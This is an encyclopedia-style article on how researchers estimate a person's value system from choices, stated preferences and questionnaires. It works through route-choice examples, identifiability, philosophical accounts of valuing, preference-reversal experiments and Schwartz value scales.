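# Estimating an individual's value system from choices and stated preferences

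## Values, value systems and the estimation problem

A value system is the relative importance that an agent gives to a set of values, such as safety, freedom, fairness or efficiency. It matters most when values conflict. Two people may both care about freedom and safety and still disagree about a lockdown, because one puts safety first. Nobody can observe a value system directly, so psychologists, economists and computer scientists estimate it from questionnaire answers, the options people choose, sequences of actions and the reasons people give. The agent is usually a person, although some researchers apply the same methods to software agents and language models.

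### Values and preferences

Researchers have never settled on one definition of a value. Rohan (2000), in *A Rose by Any Name*, called the inconsistency of definitions in the field "epidemic". One well-known definition, quoted in the Encyclopedia of Religion and Society, comes from the social psychologist Milton Rokeach's *The Nature of Human Values* (1973). Rokeach defined a value as a lasting belief that one way of acting, or one final state of affairs, is preferable to its opposite, and a value system as an arrangement of such beliefs by relative importance.

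Shalom Schwartz, the psychologist behind a widely used theory of ten basic values, also includes relative importance in his account of values. His *Understanding values* (2022) distinguishes values from norms and attitudes because values apply beyond particular actions and situations. People use them as standards for judging actions, policies, other people and events. Almost any action bears on several competing values, so the trade-off among them guides behaviour. The European Social Survey's *ESS core questionnaire human values* (2023) follows the same account and applies it to whole cultures as well as individuals.

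A value in this sense is an abstract standard that an agent treats as a reason for or against options, not just something the agent likes. The encyclopedia entry *Social Values and Norms* counts a preference for an equitable distribution of rewards as a value, but not a preference for vanilla over chocolate ice cream.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) defines a preference as a subjective comparison of the form "agent A prefers X to Y", where X and Y are typically options such as policies or building designs. The comparison is partial if the agent considers only one aspect, and total if the agent considers everything relevant. Hausman (2012), in *Preferences, Comparative Evaluations, and Reasons*, illustrates the difference with Margaret Thatcher, who might object to state health care on ideological grounds but favour strengthening the National Health Service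 on political ones. To reach a total preference, she has to resolve this conflict, and a value system describes how an agent does that.

Computer scientists often use the term "value preferences" to mean that an agent ranks one value above another. A preference between values differs from a preference between options, and the two can conflict.

### An example with two routes

*Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example of this. A driver who cares about efficiency and sustainability can take one of two routes. Route 1 is a short trip through a congested city centre. Route 2 uses the highway, takes slightly longer and burns much less fuel. A grounding function scores each option on each value, and a modeller can write it by hand or learn it from data. Here the efficiency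 score is negative travel time and the sustainability score is negative fuel consumption, so scores closer to zero are better.

| | Efficiency | Sustainability | Total with weights (2, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Route 1 | −1.8 | −2.0 | −5.6 |
| Route 2 | −2.1 | −1.2 | −5.4 |

The driver's value weights are 2 for efficiency and 1 for sustainability. Each weight multiplies the score on its value, and the driver picks the route with the higher sum:

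- Route 1: 2 × (−1.8) + 1 × (−2.0) = −5.6
- Route 2: 2 × (−2.1) + 1 × (−1.2) = −5.4

Route 2 has the higher total score, even though efficiency has the larger weight and route 1 is more efficient. Route 1 scores 0.3 higher on efficiency, which becomes 0.6 when doubled by the weight, but it scores 0.8 lower on sustainability. An observer who saw the driver take route 2 would be wrong to conclude that the driver ranks sustainability first.

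The weights have no meaning apart from the scores. If the modeller measures fuel in a unit four times as large, the sustainability scores shrink to −0.5 and −0.3, and the weights that give the same totals as before are (2, 4). Sustainability now has the larger weight, although nothing about the driver has changed. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues warn of this dependence on units. "Efficiency weighs twice as much" means that one unit on the efficiency scale makes up for two units on the sustainability scale. Comparing two drivers' weights therefore makes sense only if the same scores suit both drivers, and people do not always interpret a value the same way. For example, one person may take fairness to mean balanced give and take, while another takes it to mean an equal division of the work.

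### Value orders and value weights

A value system comes in a qualitative and a quantitative form. The qualitative form is a value order, which ranks the values without measuring the distances between them. In *Value Preferences Estimation and Disambiguation in Hybrid Participatory Systems*, Liscio, Siebert and colleagues (2024) define a value system as a set of values and a ranking of them. For any two values, the person either ranks one above the other or ranks them equally. They concede that people may find some values incomparable, in which case a partial order, which leaves some pairs unranked, would describe them better.

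Gaps can have several causes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes comparisons that an agent has not yet worked out, comparisons that the agent could settle in more than one way, and comparisons that the agent cannot settle at all. An estimated order can also have gaps because the researcher has too little data. If someone's estimated order leaves privacy and security unranked against each other, the researcher cannot tell from the gap alone which cause applies.

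Value weights are the quantitative form, with one number per value. They carry more information than an order, and that extra information can change the choice. Drivers with weights (2, 1) and (10, 1) both rank efficiency above sustainability, but for the second driver the totals are −20.0 for route 1 and −22.2 for route 2, so that driver takes route 1, through the city. An order predicts a choice only when combined with a rule for applying it. A lexicographic rule, for example, counts a lower value only when the options tie on every higher one. Under this rule, a driver who puts efficiency first takes route 1 however much fuel it burns.

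Adding up weighted scores is also a substantive assumption, because it lets a large gain on one value compensate for a loss on another. An agent who gives the second value strict priority would refuse that trade. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, adding scores also requires strong assumptions of independence, which roughly means that how much an agent cares about fuel must not depend on how long the trip takes. Dietrich and List (2013), in *A reason-based theory of rational choice*, propose a less restrictive theory in which the agent weighs whole combinations of reasons against one another, so two considerations together can count for more or less than the sum of their separate weights. This leaves the researcher with more to estimate from the same choices.

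The term "value system" has a second use in computer science. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues use it for the agent's resulting ranking of the options, and treat the weights as part of a function that represents this ranking. *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) connects the two uses by deriving preferences over courses of action from a grounding and the importance attached to values. The distinction between weights and ranking matters for estimation because drivers with different weights can rank the same two routes identically.

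### Three tasks

Estimating one agent's priorities is the middle step of a longer process. Liscio, Lera-Leri and colleagues (2023), in *Value Inference in Sociotechnical Systems*, divide this process into identification, estimation and aggregation. Identification produces a list of the values that bear on a decision. Estimation uses that list and a person's behaviour, meaning both their actions and their justifications for them, to infer that person's value system. Aggregation combines individual value systems into one or more value systems for the group.

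Flaws in the list of values carry over into the estimate. If the driver took the highway because it felt safer, but the list contains only efficiency and sustainability, the estimate will wrongly attribute the choice to sustainability. General lists such as Schwartz's are less likely to omit a relevant value, but Liscio and colleagues consider them too generic for practical use. They also point out that priorities shift with context. A person who usually puts freedom above safety may reverse the two in a pandemic, so a value system estimated in one setting may not hold in another.

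In one example of how estimation can go wrong, Amber takes part in an online consultation on COVID-19 rules. The value system estimated for her differs noticeably from the one computed for society, and a software agent looks for the reason. The list of values may lack something she cares about, or her behaviour may have been misinterpreted. Amber may also dispute that she differs from society at all, which would cast doubt on how individual value systems were aggregated.

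When individual value systems are aggregated, a consensus close to the majority can be far from a minority, and a rule that protects the most distant person can give a different result. *Decentralized Value Systems Agreements* (2026) argues that one consensus often fails to represent a divided population, and instead forms several groups, each with its own agreement. These problems arise only after somebody has estimated the individual value systems, and no aggregation rule can correct a bad estimate of Amber's.

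### Identifiability

*A general theory of identification* (Basse and Bojinov, 2020) gives the usual definition of an identifiable parameter as one whose different values always imply different distributions of the data. This definition sets aside errors that come from small samples. If two values of a parameter imply the same distribution, no amount of data can distinguish them.

The driver's weights fail this test when the only data are choices between routes 1 and 2. Four candidate value systems give these totals:

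| Weights (efficiency, sustainability) | Route 1 | Route 2 | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 3) | −7.8 | −5.7 | Route 2 |
| (1, 1) | −3.8 | −3.3 | Route 2 |
| (2, 1) | −5.6 | −5.4 | Route 2 |
| (3, 1) | −7.4 | −7.5 | Route 1 |

The driver's choice of route 2 rules out only (3, 1). Of the remaining candidates, one puts sustainability first, one ranks the two values equally, and one puts efficiency first. If the driver always picks the route with the higher total, observing the same trip again adds no information. Only a choice between options whose scores differ from those of these routes could rule out more candidates.

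Econometricians call this situation set identification, which means that the data narrow a quantity down to a set of possible values but no further (Lewbel, 2018, *The Identification Zoo*). The driver's single choice puts an upper limit on the ratio of efficiency's weight to sustainability's, and every ratio below that limit remains possible.

Part of the ambiguity is harmless because different weights can represent the same value system. Weights of (4, 2) double every total that (2, 1) produces, so the two rank every pair of routes the same way. Researchers usually rescale the weights to sum to one, which turns both into (2/3, 1/3). In contrast, (1, 3) and (2, 1) are different value systems that happen to rank two particular roads the same way.

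### Predicting choices and recovering the value system

How much this ambiguity matters depends on the purpose of the estimate. A method can predict an agent's choices without recovering the agent's value system. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues require only that the function they learn be equivalent to the agent's own, meaning that it ranks the same options in the same order. By that standard, the weights (1, 3), (1, 1) and (2, 1) are equally good if the driver can choose only between routes 1 and 2.

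Two estimates that predicted every past trip perfectly can disagree when a new road opens. Suppose route 3 opens and scores −1.7 on efficiency and −1.8 on sustainability. With weights (2, 1), its total is −5.2, and the driver switches to it from route 2. With weights (1, 1), its total is −3.5 against −3.3 for route 2, and the driver stays on route 2.

Research on reward learning, in which a computer infers from behaviour what an agent is trying to achieve, has made this point precise. A reward function scores states and actions, and a weighted sum of values is one example. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) treats ambiguity as harmless if all the reward functions compatible with the data lead to the same result in the intended use. A follow-up, *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), compares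 a data source with an application, and counts the data as sufficient when any two reward functions that would produce the same data also give the same output in the application. By this test, choices between routes 1 and 2 are sufficient for forecasting further choices between those routes, but not for planning new roads.

Weights that nobody would defend can also produce accurate forecasts. Dawes (1972), in *Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor*, reported that linear models predict outcomes better than human judges do, and in his subtitle he extends the claim to random linear models. His models predicted an outside criterion, not people's choices, so the parallel is loose, but his result is still a reason to be wary of treating a high hit rate as proof that the weights are right.

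People who want estimates of value systems need different things from them. Psychologists and laypeople both hope to explain behaviour across situations. *Values psychological perspectives* (2015) notes that knowing someone's value system gives a sense of knowing what that person will do, though it calls the link between values and behaviour "presumed". An estimate used this way has to remain accurate outside the situation that produced it.

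Policy-makers have a stronger interest in recovering people's value systems. Liscio, Siebert and colleagues describe an official who drafts subsidies for solar panels. A household may have installed panels for sustainability, to save money, for both reasons or for neither, and the installation looks the same in each case. Counting installations may be enough to forecast demand for the current scheme, but to design the next one, the official needs to know which trade-off led people to install panels. The estimate is meant to describe what citizens prioritise, not what they ought to prioritise.

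Designers of software agents fall somewhere in between. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues have in mind programs that should respect a person's priorities when negotiating and reaching agreements on their behalf. Such a program can work with the wrong weights as long as they rank the available options correctly. But its designer seldom knows in advance which options the program will have to rank, and a route planner with data only on its owner's choices between routes 1 and 2 has no sound basis for deciding about route 3.

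## What choices and statements can show about values

Researchers must decide what counts as evidence of a person's value system before they can estimate it. Many economists rely on choices alone, but many philosophers hold that people sometimes choose against their own values.

Suppose Ruth is addicted to alcohol and has promised her brother she will stop drinking. On Friday she stays sober, although she badly wants a drink and could easily hide having one. On Saturday she drinks. On both days she says she wants to stop and that the promise matters to her.

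### Choices as the only evidence

In *A Note on the Pure Theory of Consumer's Behaviour* (1938), Paul Samuelson set out to describe consumers without assuming an inner quantity called utility. His theory does not need to explain why people choose what they do. If a person picks option x when y is also available, x is revealed preferred to y. Samuelson also required choices to be consistent, so the same person must not pick y on another occasion when x is available.

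Ruth breaks the consistency requirement because she had the same two options on both nights and chose differently. An economist could reply that drinking on Friday and drinking on Saturday are different options, or that her preferences changed overnight. Either reply restores consistency, but then we can no longer infer anything about Saturday's choice from Friday's.

The best-known modern defence of the choice-only approach is Gul and Pesendorfer's *The Case for Mindless Economics* (2005). They argue that economics and psychology address different questions, and that economic models make no claims about the mind or brain that psychologists could refute. Econlib (2006) compares the sensible part of this argument to rejecting the claim that a study of cats disproves a theorem about prime numbers, but criticises them for treating the separation of the fields almost as a matter of definition.

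Choices can reveal more about Ruth than the two evenings suggest. In an earlier model of temptation, Gul and Pesendorfer (2001) looked at how people choose between menus, meaning the sets of options they will face later. A menu A is worth

max [u(x) + v(x)] − max v(y),

where x and y each range over the options in A. The function u ranks options as the person would if she could commit herself in advance, and v measures how tempting each option is. Suppose that staying sober has u = 3 and v = 0, and drinking has u = 0. Ruth can keep an empty drinks cupboard or a stocked one:

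- With an empty cupboard, she can only stay sober, and the menu is worth 3.
- With a stocked cupboard and a mild craving (v = 2 for drinking), staying sober totals 3 and drinking totals 2. She stays sober, but resisting costs her 2, so the menu is worth 1.
- With a stocked cupboard and a strong craving (v = 4), drinking totals 4 and she drinks. The menu is worth 0.

Ruth prefers the empty cupboard in both cases. If she pours her bottles away on Friday morning, that choice distinguishes her from someone who simply likes to drink. Gul and Pesendorfer use u and v to summarize such choices, not to describe parts of Ruth's mind, so calling u her values requires a further assumption. She might also have emptied the cupboard because her brother was coming to visit.

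Schipper (2009) argues in *How mindless is standard economics really?* that standard economics already makes meaningful use of evidence other than choices, because it includes content that no general choice procedure can reveal.

### Commitment and total preferences

The economist Amartya Sen criticized the choice-only approach. In *Behaviour and the Concept of Preference*, Sen (1973) argued that revealed preference is interesting only because economists assume that choices reveal something separate from the choices themselves. In *Rational fools*, Sen (1977) objected to what he called definitional egoism. If economists define a person's interests by her choices, every consistent person counts as pursuing her own interests, whatever she does. According to *Amartya Sen's commitments* (2012), Sen held that personal welfare may be only one of several considerations behind a choice.

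Sen distinguishes two ways other people can affect a choice. In sympathy, another person's suffering makes the agent feel worse, so helping also helps the agent. In commitment, the agent acts because something seems right, even if it makes her worse off. He illustrates this with two boys who find a large apple and a small one. The first boy lets the second choose, and the second takes the large apple. When the first boy complains, the second asks which apple he would have taken. The first boy says the small one, and the second replies that he has nothing to complain about, because he got the small one. This reply answers the complaint if the first boy would have taken the small apple out of sympathy. His anger suggests that he would have taken it out of commitment to a rule of fairness, which the second boy has just broken.

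Ruth's sober Friday has the same ambiguity. She may have stayed sober because the thought of her brother's disappointment would have spoiled the drink, or she may have expected to enjoy it and abstained only because she had promised. On Sen's account, an observer needs evidence beyond the choice to tell which, such as what she says about the promise or whether she resents people who break promises.

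Hausman accepts that choices do not define preferences, but he treats commitments as part of preferences rather than opposed to them. He reads standard economics as assuming that preferences are complete, transitive, independent of context and stable, and that they determine choice together with beliefs and constraints. The last assumption works only if preferences include everything that influences choice besides beliefs and constraints, including moral commitments. By this definition, Ruth prefers to keep her promise on Friday, even if she would enjoy the drink more.

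Defining preference by choice leaves out beliefs. In an example from Francesco Guala that Hausman uses, Vincent and Tony both eat at Pizza Bella Napoli. Vincent likes it best, but Tony prefers Pizza Vesuvio and wrongly believes it is closed. They make the same visible choice despite having opposite preferences. Johanna Thoma (2021) defends revealed preference by describing each person's options as that person sees them, so that Tony never chose between the two restaurants. Hausman answers that an observer can then no longer infer the options from the behaviour. He adds that people have preferences about things they never get to choose, such as who wins an election, and that these preferences help explain how they vote. In *What Preferences Really Are* (2018), Erik Angner rejects Hausman's definition and doubts that economics needs an explicit one.

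A person's value system is only one of the things that determine a total preference. Ruth's total preference on Saturday was to drink, but both her craving and her values contributed to it. Hausman himself considers the standard model uninformative about how desires, intentions and self-command interact, which is the question in Ruth's case.

### Valuing and desiring

*Free Agency* (Watson, 1975) gives a philosophical account of how a person can act against her own values. An agent's valuational system is the set of considerations that, combined with her factual beliefs, yields judgements about the best thing to do, all things considered. Her motivational system is whatever actually moves her to act. The two systems largely agree in a free agent but diverge in a compulsive one.

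Wanting and valuing can differ in two ways. A person may want something more strongly than she values it, or want it without valuing it at all. Watson's example of the second is a squash player who, while losing badly, wants to smash his opponent in the face with the racquet. The player places no value on injuring his opponent, not even as a small benefit outweighed by other considerations.

A value weight of zero can produce the same behaviour as a small positive weight, so choices alone may not show which one a person has. Watson compares a celibate who sees some value in sex but more in abstinence with a man who thinks his sexual desires are the devil's work. Both abstain, but only the celibate regards abstaining as a loss, so asking each man whether he is giving up anything of value could distinguish them. Likewise, if Ruth stays sober, she may or may not think she is giving up something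 worthwhile.

Watson identifies a person's values with the principles and ends they would put forward in a "cool and non-self-deceptive moment" as part of a good and defensible life. Because a strong desire can temporarily affect Ruth's judgement, what she says on a calm morning is better evidence of her values than what she says with a drink in front of her. Calm statements can also mislead. Someone brought up to say that divorce is wicked may feel guilty about divorcing and still, on reflection, see no reason to stay married. On Watson's account, their aversion to divorce comes from upbringing and is not one of their values.

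Behaviour is still a check on stated values. If a person were never inclined to act on a supposed value in suitable circumstances, Watson would take this as evidence that she does not hold it. Ruth's sober Friday supports her statements, which would be hard to believe if she never resisted a drink or tried to avoid one.

Research on addiction gives some support to the idea that a person can want something without valuing it. Holton and Berridge (2014) conclude in *Addiction between compulsion and choice* that an addicted person's desire for the drug "takes on a life of its own". Flanagan writes in *What is it like to be an addict* that he sincerely told himself, his family and mental health professionals that he wanted not to use, but he used again and again.

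Others doubt that observers can set addictive behaviour aside so easily. Savulescu and Foddy, in *A Liberal Account of Addiction*, treat addictive desires as strong, regular appetites, and hold that nobody knows whether an addict values anything more than satisfying them. Pickard, in *Craving for drugs*, argues that craving is not irresistible. If she is right, Ruth had some control on Saturday, and an observer cannot dismiss her drinking as a malfunction. Holton and Berridge also seek a middle position, allowing that people may control how a craving affects what they do even if they cannot control the craving itself. If so, Ruth's drinking on Saturday is still evidence about her values, but only weak evidence.

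Watson's account also faces the objection, made in *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I*, that he gives no criteria for deciding which values are rational and so merely moves the demand for justification from desires to values. A researcher describing Ruth's values does not have to justify them, but does need a reason to trust her calm statements more than her conduct.

### Wanting to want, and treating something as a reason

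In *Dispositional theories of value*, David Lewis (1999) says roughly that something is a value if people would be disposed, under ideal conditions, to value it. He takes valuing something to be desiring to desire it, and the ideal condition to be the fullest possible imaginative acquaintance with it. An addict who wants a drug but wishes he did not want it does not value it.

So the relevant evidence about Ruth is what she wants to want, preferably after she has vividly imagined life with and without drinking. If she would gladly take a pill that removed her craving, Lewis's account suggests that she does not value drinking. Her willingness is less clear evidence if she would take the pill only to avoid hangovers.

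Watson had already objected to giving higher-order desires this role, in reply to the philosopher Harry Frankfurt. A desire about a desire is still a desire, and Ruth may not care whether it prevails over her other desires. Watson adds that people usually deliberate about what to do, not about which of their desires should move them. Ruth asks herself whether to keep her promise, and her wish to be free of the craving follows from her answer.

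Scheffler (2010) likewise separates valuing something from wanting it and from wanting to want it. According to Garthoff's review of *Equality and Tradition*, he also denies that valuing something is the same as believing it is valuable. A person can believe that bird-watching is valuable without valuing it herself. On Scheffler's account, someone who values a thing believes it is good, is open to a range of emotions about it, regards them as fitting, and treats considerations about it as reasons when deciding what to do.

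Under this account, the most direct evidence of Ruth's values is the reasons she considers when making decisions. If she weighs the promise on both nights, and on Sunday feels guilty and thinks the guilt is deserved, she values keeping her word even though she broke it once. If she drank on Saturday without thinking of the promise, and felt nothing afterwards, her statements would be much weaker evidence of what she values. Liscio, Siebert and colleagues base a method of estimating value systems on Scheffler's view.

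Researchers cannot observe deliberation directly, and people may invent reasons after the fact. Scheffler's account is also more useful for judging whether Ruth values her promise than how much she values it. A list of her reasons would not show how much she values keeping her word relative to enjoying an evening.

### Preference reversals

All these accounts can allow for conflict and error, but estimating someone's value system also assumes that they have reasonably stable priorities. Psychologists have cast doubt on this assumption by asking people to evaluate the same options in different ways.

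Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, gave 173 students six pairs of bets. Each pair combined a likely modest win with a less likely large one. One pair looked like this:

| | Chance of winning | Chance of losing | Average result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safer bet | 99% to win $4 | 1% to lose $1 | $3.95 |
| Riskier bet | 33% to win $16 | 67% to lose $2 | $3.94 |

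The students first chose one bet from each pair. Later they saw the bets one at a time and named the lowest price at which they would sell each. A student with a single ranking of the bets should put the higher price on the bet he chose. But 127 of the 173 students (73%) reversed their preference every time they had chosen the safer bet, putting the higher price on the riskier one. The opposite reversal was much less common, and 83% of the students never made it. Carelessness would have produced errors in both directions.

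The economists David Grether and Charles Plott (1979) suspected that the effect came from flaws in the experiments, such as weak incentives, but it persisted when they paid people according to their decisions. Amos Tversky, Slovic and Daniel Kahneman (1990) later found that only about a tenth of the reversals involved intransitive preferences, while about two thirds came from people overpricing the riskier bet. Naming a price in dollars seems to draw attention to the dollar amounts, so the size of the prize counts for more than it does when people choose between bets.

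### Weights that change with the question

Gambles are a long way from values such as safety and thrift. Tversky, Shmuel Sattath and Slovic (1988), in *Contingent Weighting in Judgment and Choice*, came closer with a problem about road deaths in Israel, where about 600 people died in traffic each year. Respondents compared two safety programmes:

| | Expected deaths per year | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
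| Programme X | 500 | $55 million |
| Programme Y | 570 | $12 million |

When respondents chose between the programmes, 67% chose X, which saves more lives. Other respondents did a matching task, in which they received the same table with one number missing and filled in the number that would make the programmes equally attractive. Their answers also imply a preference. If the cost of X is missing and a respondent writes $40 million, then X is too expensive for them at $55 million, so they must prefer Y. Only 4% of the matching answers implied a preference for X.

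The two methods give very different weights. X costs $43 million more than Y and prevents 70 more deaths, or about $0.61 million per additional death prevented. Most people who chose were willing to pay at least that much, but almost no one who matched was. In a similar problem about hiring an engineer, 65% chose the candidate with better technical knowledge over one with better human relations, but only 34% of the matching answers favoured the same candidate.

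Tversky and colleagues explain these results by proposing that people give the more important attribute more weight, relative to the less important one, when choosing than when matching. People can choose by using a qualitative argument, such as that lives matter more than money. When they match, they have to work out how much money a life is worth, and they give cost more weight.

Respondents may well rank lives above money in both tasks, so these experiments cast more doubt on estimates of how much weight people give each value than on estimates of how they rank them. The experiments also show that a questionnaire and a choice study can disagree even if neither has any measurement error.

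### Are preferences discovered or constructed?

Slovic (1995) concluded in *The Construction of Preference* that people often have no stored ranking to report. They form one when asked, and the method of asking influences the result. If this is right, the question of a person's true trade-off between lives and money may have no answer until the researcher picks a method.

People who construct their answers when asked can still rank related products consistently. In *Coherent Arbitrariness*, Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec (2003) asked 55 business students whether they would buy various products at a dollar price equal to the last two digits of their social security number, then asked for the most they would pay. The fifth of the students with the highest digits offered $56 on average for a cordless keyboard, compared with $16 for the fifth with the lowest. Although this irrelevant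 number shifted their prices, nearly all the students offered more for the keyboard than for a trackball.

Plott (1996) defends a more optimistic view, the discovered preference hypothesis, which holds that people have consistent preferences but need practice, feedback and incentives to discover them. On this view, people's early answers are poor evidence of their preferences, but their answers become better evidence with experience. Some experiments support the hypothesis. Yun-Peng Chu and Ruey-Ling Chu (1990) traded repeatedly with people who reversed their preferences, taking money from them each round, and the reversals largely disappeared after a few rounds.

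However, consistency could improve for another reason. Graham Loomes, Chris Starmer and Robert Sugden (2003), in *Do Anomalies Disappear in Repeated Markets?*, found that people's bids moved towards the market prices they had seen in earlier rounds. People may have been adjusting to the market instead of discovering what they wanted. And even if Plott is right about markets, people get little practice in deciding between lives and public money, and rarely learn whether they decided well.

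### A partial ranking from conflicting choices

Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel (2009), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, propose a way to use inconsistent choices without deciding what caused the inconsistency. They record both the available options and what they call ancillary conditions, such as the wording of a question or the time of day, which may affect a choice but do not affect how good the options are. Option x ranks above y only if the person never chooses y when x is available, under any ancillary conditions. The ranking has no cycles, but it can leave many pairs unranked.

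Applied to road safety, this rule would turn a single weight into a range. For example, an official's choices might imply that preventing a death is worth $0.61 million, while their matching answers imply $0.40 million. If both kinds of answer guide real decisions, the range runs from $0.40 million to $0.61 million. A programme that costs $0.30 million per death prevented is better than doing nothing at either value. One that costs $0.50 million is better at the higher value but worse at the lower, so the rule cannot rank it against doing nothing, and more answers of the same kinds would not change that.

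Ruth chose sobriety on one night and drinking on the other, so neither ranks above the other. Bernheim and Rangel allow researchers to discard choices that rest on a mistake, for example when someone misunderstands the options, and they accept evidence from psychology and neuroscience to identify such mistakes. In an earlier model of addiction (2004), they treated some drug use as an error triggered by environmental cues. If a researcher discards Saturday's choice on these grounds, sobriety ranks above drinking. But that result depends on the theory of error, and someone who follows Savulescu and Foddy would not discard the choice.

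### Values without a common scale

Some gaps in a ranking may come from the values themselves. Joseph Raz (1986), in *The Morality of Freedom*, calls two options incommensurable if neither is better than the other and they are not equally good. Slightly improving one option can show whether they are equally good. If someone cannot decide between careers in law and music because they are equally good, a slightly higher salary in law would settle the matter. If she is still undecided after the raise, they were not equally good.

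Raz also argues that refusing certain exchanges can be part of what it means to hold a value, and that people who would give up a friend for money do not understand friendship. People asked in a survey how much money they would accept to give up a friend may refuse to name an amount. It would be wrong to record this refusal as an infinite weight on friendship, because the same people take better-paid jobs that leave them less time for their friends.

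Ruth Chang (2002), in *The Possibility of Parity*, agrees that an option can be neither better than, worse than, nor equal to another, but denies that such options are beyond comparison. She compares Mozart and Michelangelo by imagining a very bad sculptor, who is clearly less creative than Mozart. If the sculptor improves in small steps until he is as good as Michelangelo, it is hard to believe that one small step could make him impossible to compare with Mozart. Chang concludes that Mozart and Michelangelo are comparable and stand in a fourth relation, which she calls being on a par. John Broome (1997) argues instead that "better than" is vague, and that in hard cases it is indeterminate which option is better.

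A single set of value weights cannot represent options that are incommensurable or on a par. It gives each option one total, so any two options are either ranked or tied, and the smallest improvement breaks a tie. A set of several weightings can leave two options unranked if one counts as better only when all the weightings agree. For the driver choosing between the city and the highway, weights of (2, 1) for efficiency and sustainability favour route 2, while weights of (3, 1) favour route 1, so a set containing both leaves the routes unranked. If a repair improves route 2's sustainability score by 0.01, its total rises by only 0.01 under either weighting. The two weightings still disagree, so the routes stay unranked, as Raz's test requires.

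When a driver has to take one of two roads, a single trip does not show whether she prefers that route, is indifferent or cannot rank the two. Offering her slightly improved versions of each route would help to rule out indifference, but it would not show whether her values are incommensurable or she has not finished deciding.

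## Questionnaires, rankings and trade-off questions

Psychologists usually estimate a person's value system by asking them to rank a list of values, rate values one at a time, or say how much of one value they would trade for another. People weight attributes differently depending on how they respond, so estimates from different formats may disagree. The format also limits what researchers can learn. For example, they cannot derive weights from a ranking.

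### Ranking a list of values

Rokeach's Value Survey has two lists of 18 values each. The first contains terminal values, which are states of affairs worth reaching, such as freedom, equality and a world at peace. The second contains instrumental values, which are ways of behaving, such as being honest, ambitious or obedient. Respondents receive each list in alphabetical order and rank its values by their importance as guiding principles in their lives.

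Each rearranged list is already a value order, so the researcher has nothing to compute. But respondents rank terminal and instrumental values separately and never compare one kind with the other, which leaves out 324 of the 630 possible pairs among the 36 values. For example, if a woman ranks freedom first on one list and honesty first on the other, the researcher still can't tell whether she would lie to stay free.

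The survey does not allow ties either, so she has to rank equality above or below freedom even if she finds them equally important. The ranks on each list always average 9.5, so someone devoted to all 18 values gets the same average as someone who cares little about any of them.

According to *Review of Best-Worst Scaling Method*, respondents also often struggle to rank more than seven items, and long rankings tend to have low test-retest reliability, meaning the same people rank the items differently the second time.

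### Rating values one at a time

Schwartz replaced the ranking with ratings and sorted values into ten broad types: power, achievement, hedonism, stimulation, self-direction, universalism, benevolence, tradition, conformity and security. They form a circle in this order, with security next to power. The same action can often serve neighbouring values, while values on opposite sides tend to conflict. Power and achievement, which concern a person's own status and success, lie opposite universalism and benevolence, which concern the welfare of others.

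Schwartz (2021), in *A Repository of Schwartz Value Scales with Instructions and an Introduction*, compares his four main questionnaires. In the oldest, the Schwartz Value Survey (SVS), respondents read a list of abstract terms such as "equality" and "wealth" and pick the most and least important. They use these as anchors when rating the other terms, from −1 (opposed to my values) to 7 (of supreme importance). The researcher then averages the ratings of the terms that belong to each value.

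The SVS works only if people have put their values into abstract words and can report them. Schwartz's Portrait Values Questionnaire (PVQ) requires less of them. Respondents read short descriptions of people, such as "It is important to her to have a good time" for hedonism, and rate how similar each person is to them on a six-point scale from "not like me at all" to "very much like me". The researcher again averages the answers for each value. The PVQ has a 40-item version, a 21-item version for the European Social Survey, and a revised version, the PVQ-RR, which researchers can also use to measure 19 narrower values within the ten.

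| | Items | Minutes to complete | Average alpha | Samples that distinguished all ten values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVS | 57 | 10–20 | .61 | 30% |
| PVQ, 40 items | 40 | 4–8 | .64 | 44% |
| PVQ, 21 items | 21 | 2–5 | .57 | 79% |
| PVQ-RR | 57 | 4–8 | .77 | 80% |

Alpha measures how closely the answers to items for the same value agree, with 1 as the maximum. The 21-item version has a low alpha partly because it has only two or three items per value. Its good result in the last column is partly due to the survey's samples, which all exceeded 1,000 people and came from relatively developed countries, where respondents usually distinguish the values better. *Measuring the Refined Theory of Individual Values in 49 Cultural Groups* (Schwartz and Cieciuch, 2021) tested the PVQ-RR on 53,472 people and found that it measured 15 of the 19 narrower values reliably in the vast majority of groups.

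An alpha around .6 is a bigger problem for one person's estimate than for a country's average, because random errors largely cancel out over thousands of respondents. If one respondent's scores for two values differ by half a point, asking the same questions again could easily reverse their order.

GESIS, a German social science institute, documents the 21-item version with a scale that runs from 1 ("very much like me") to 6 ("not like me at all"). A researcher who forgets to reverse these numbers will rank every respondent's values backwards.

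### Subtracting each person's mean

People use rating scales in different ways. Soutar (2021) lists several resulting problems, including acquiescence, in which respondents rate most items as important. The usual correction is centring, which means subtracting each person's average rating from all of that person's ratings. In this invented example, three people rate four values from 1 to 6, with 6 as the most important:

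| | Benevolence | Security | Achievement | Tradition | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nadia, raw | 6 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| Omar, raw | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Petra, raw | 5 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Nadia, centred | +1 | 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Omar, centred | +1 | 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Petra, centred | +2 | −1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |

Nadia's raw ratings are all two points higher than Omar's, but their centred scores are identical. The ratings fit two explanations equally well. Omar may have the same values as Nadia but avoid the top of the scale, in which case centring has removed an error, or he may care less than she does about all four values, in which case it has removed a real difference.

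Centred scores can also reverse a comparison between people. Nadia rates benevolence at 6 and Petra rates it at 5, but Petra has the higher centred score because her rating is higher relative to the average of her own ratings. This does not mean that she cares about benevolence more than Nadia does.

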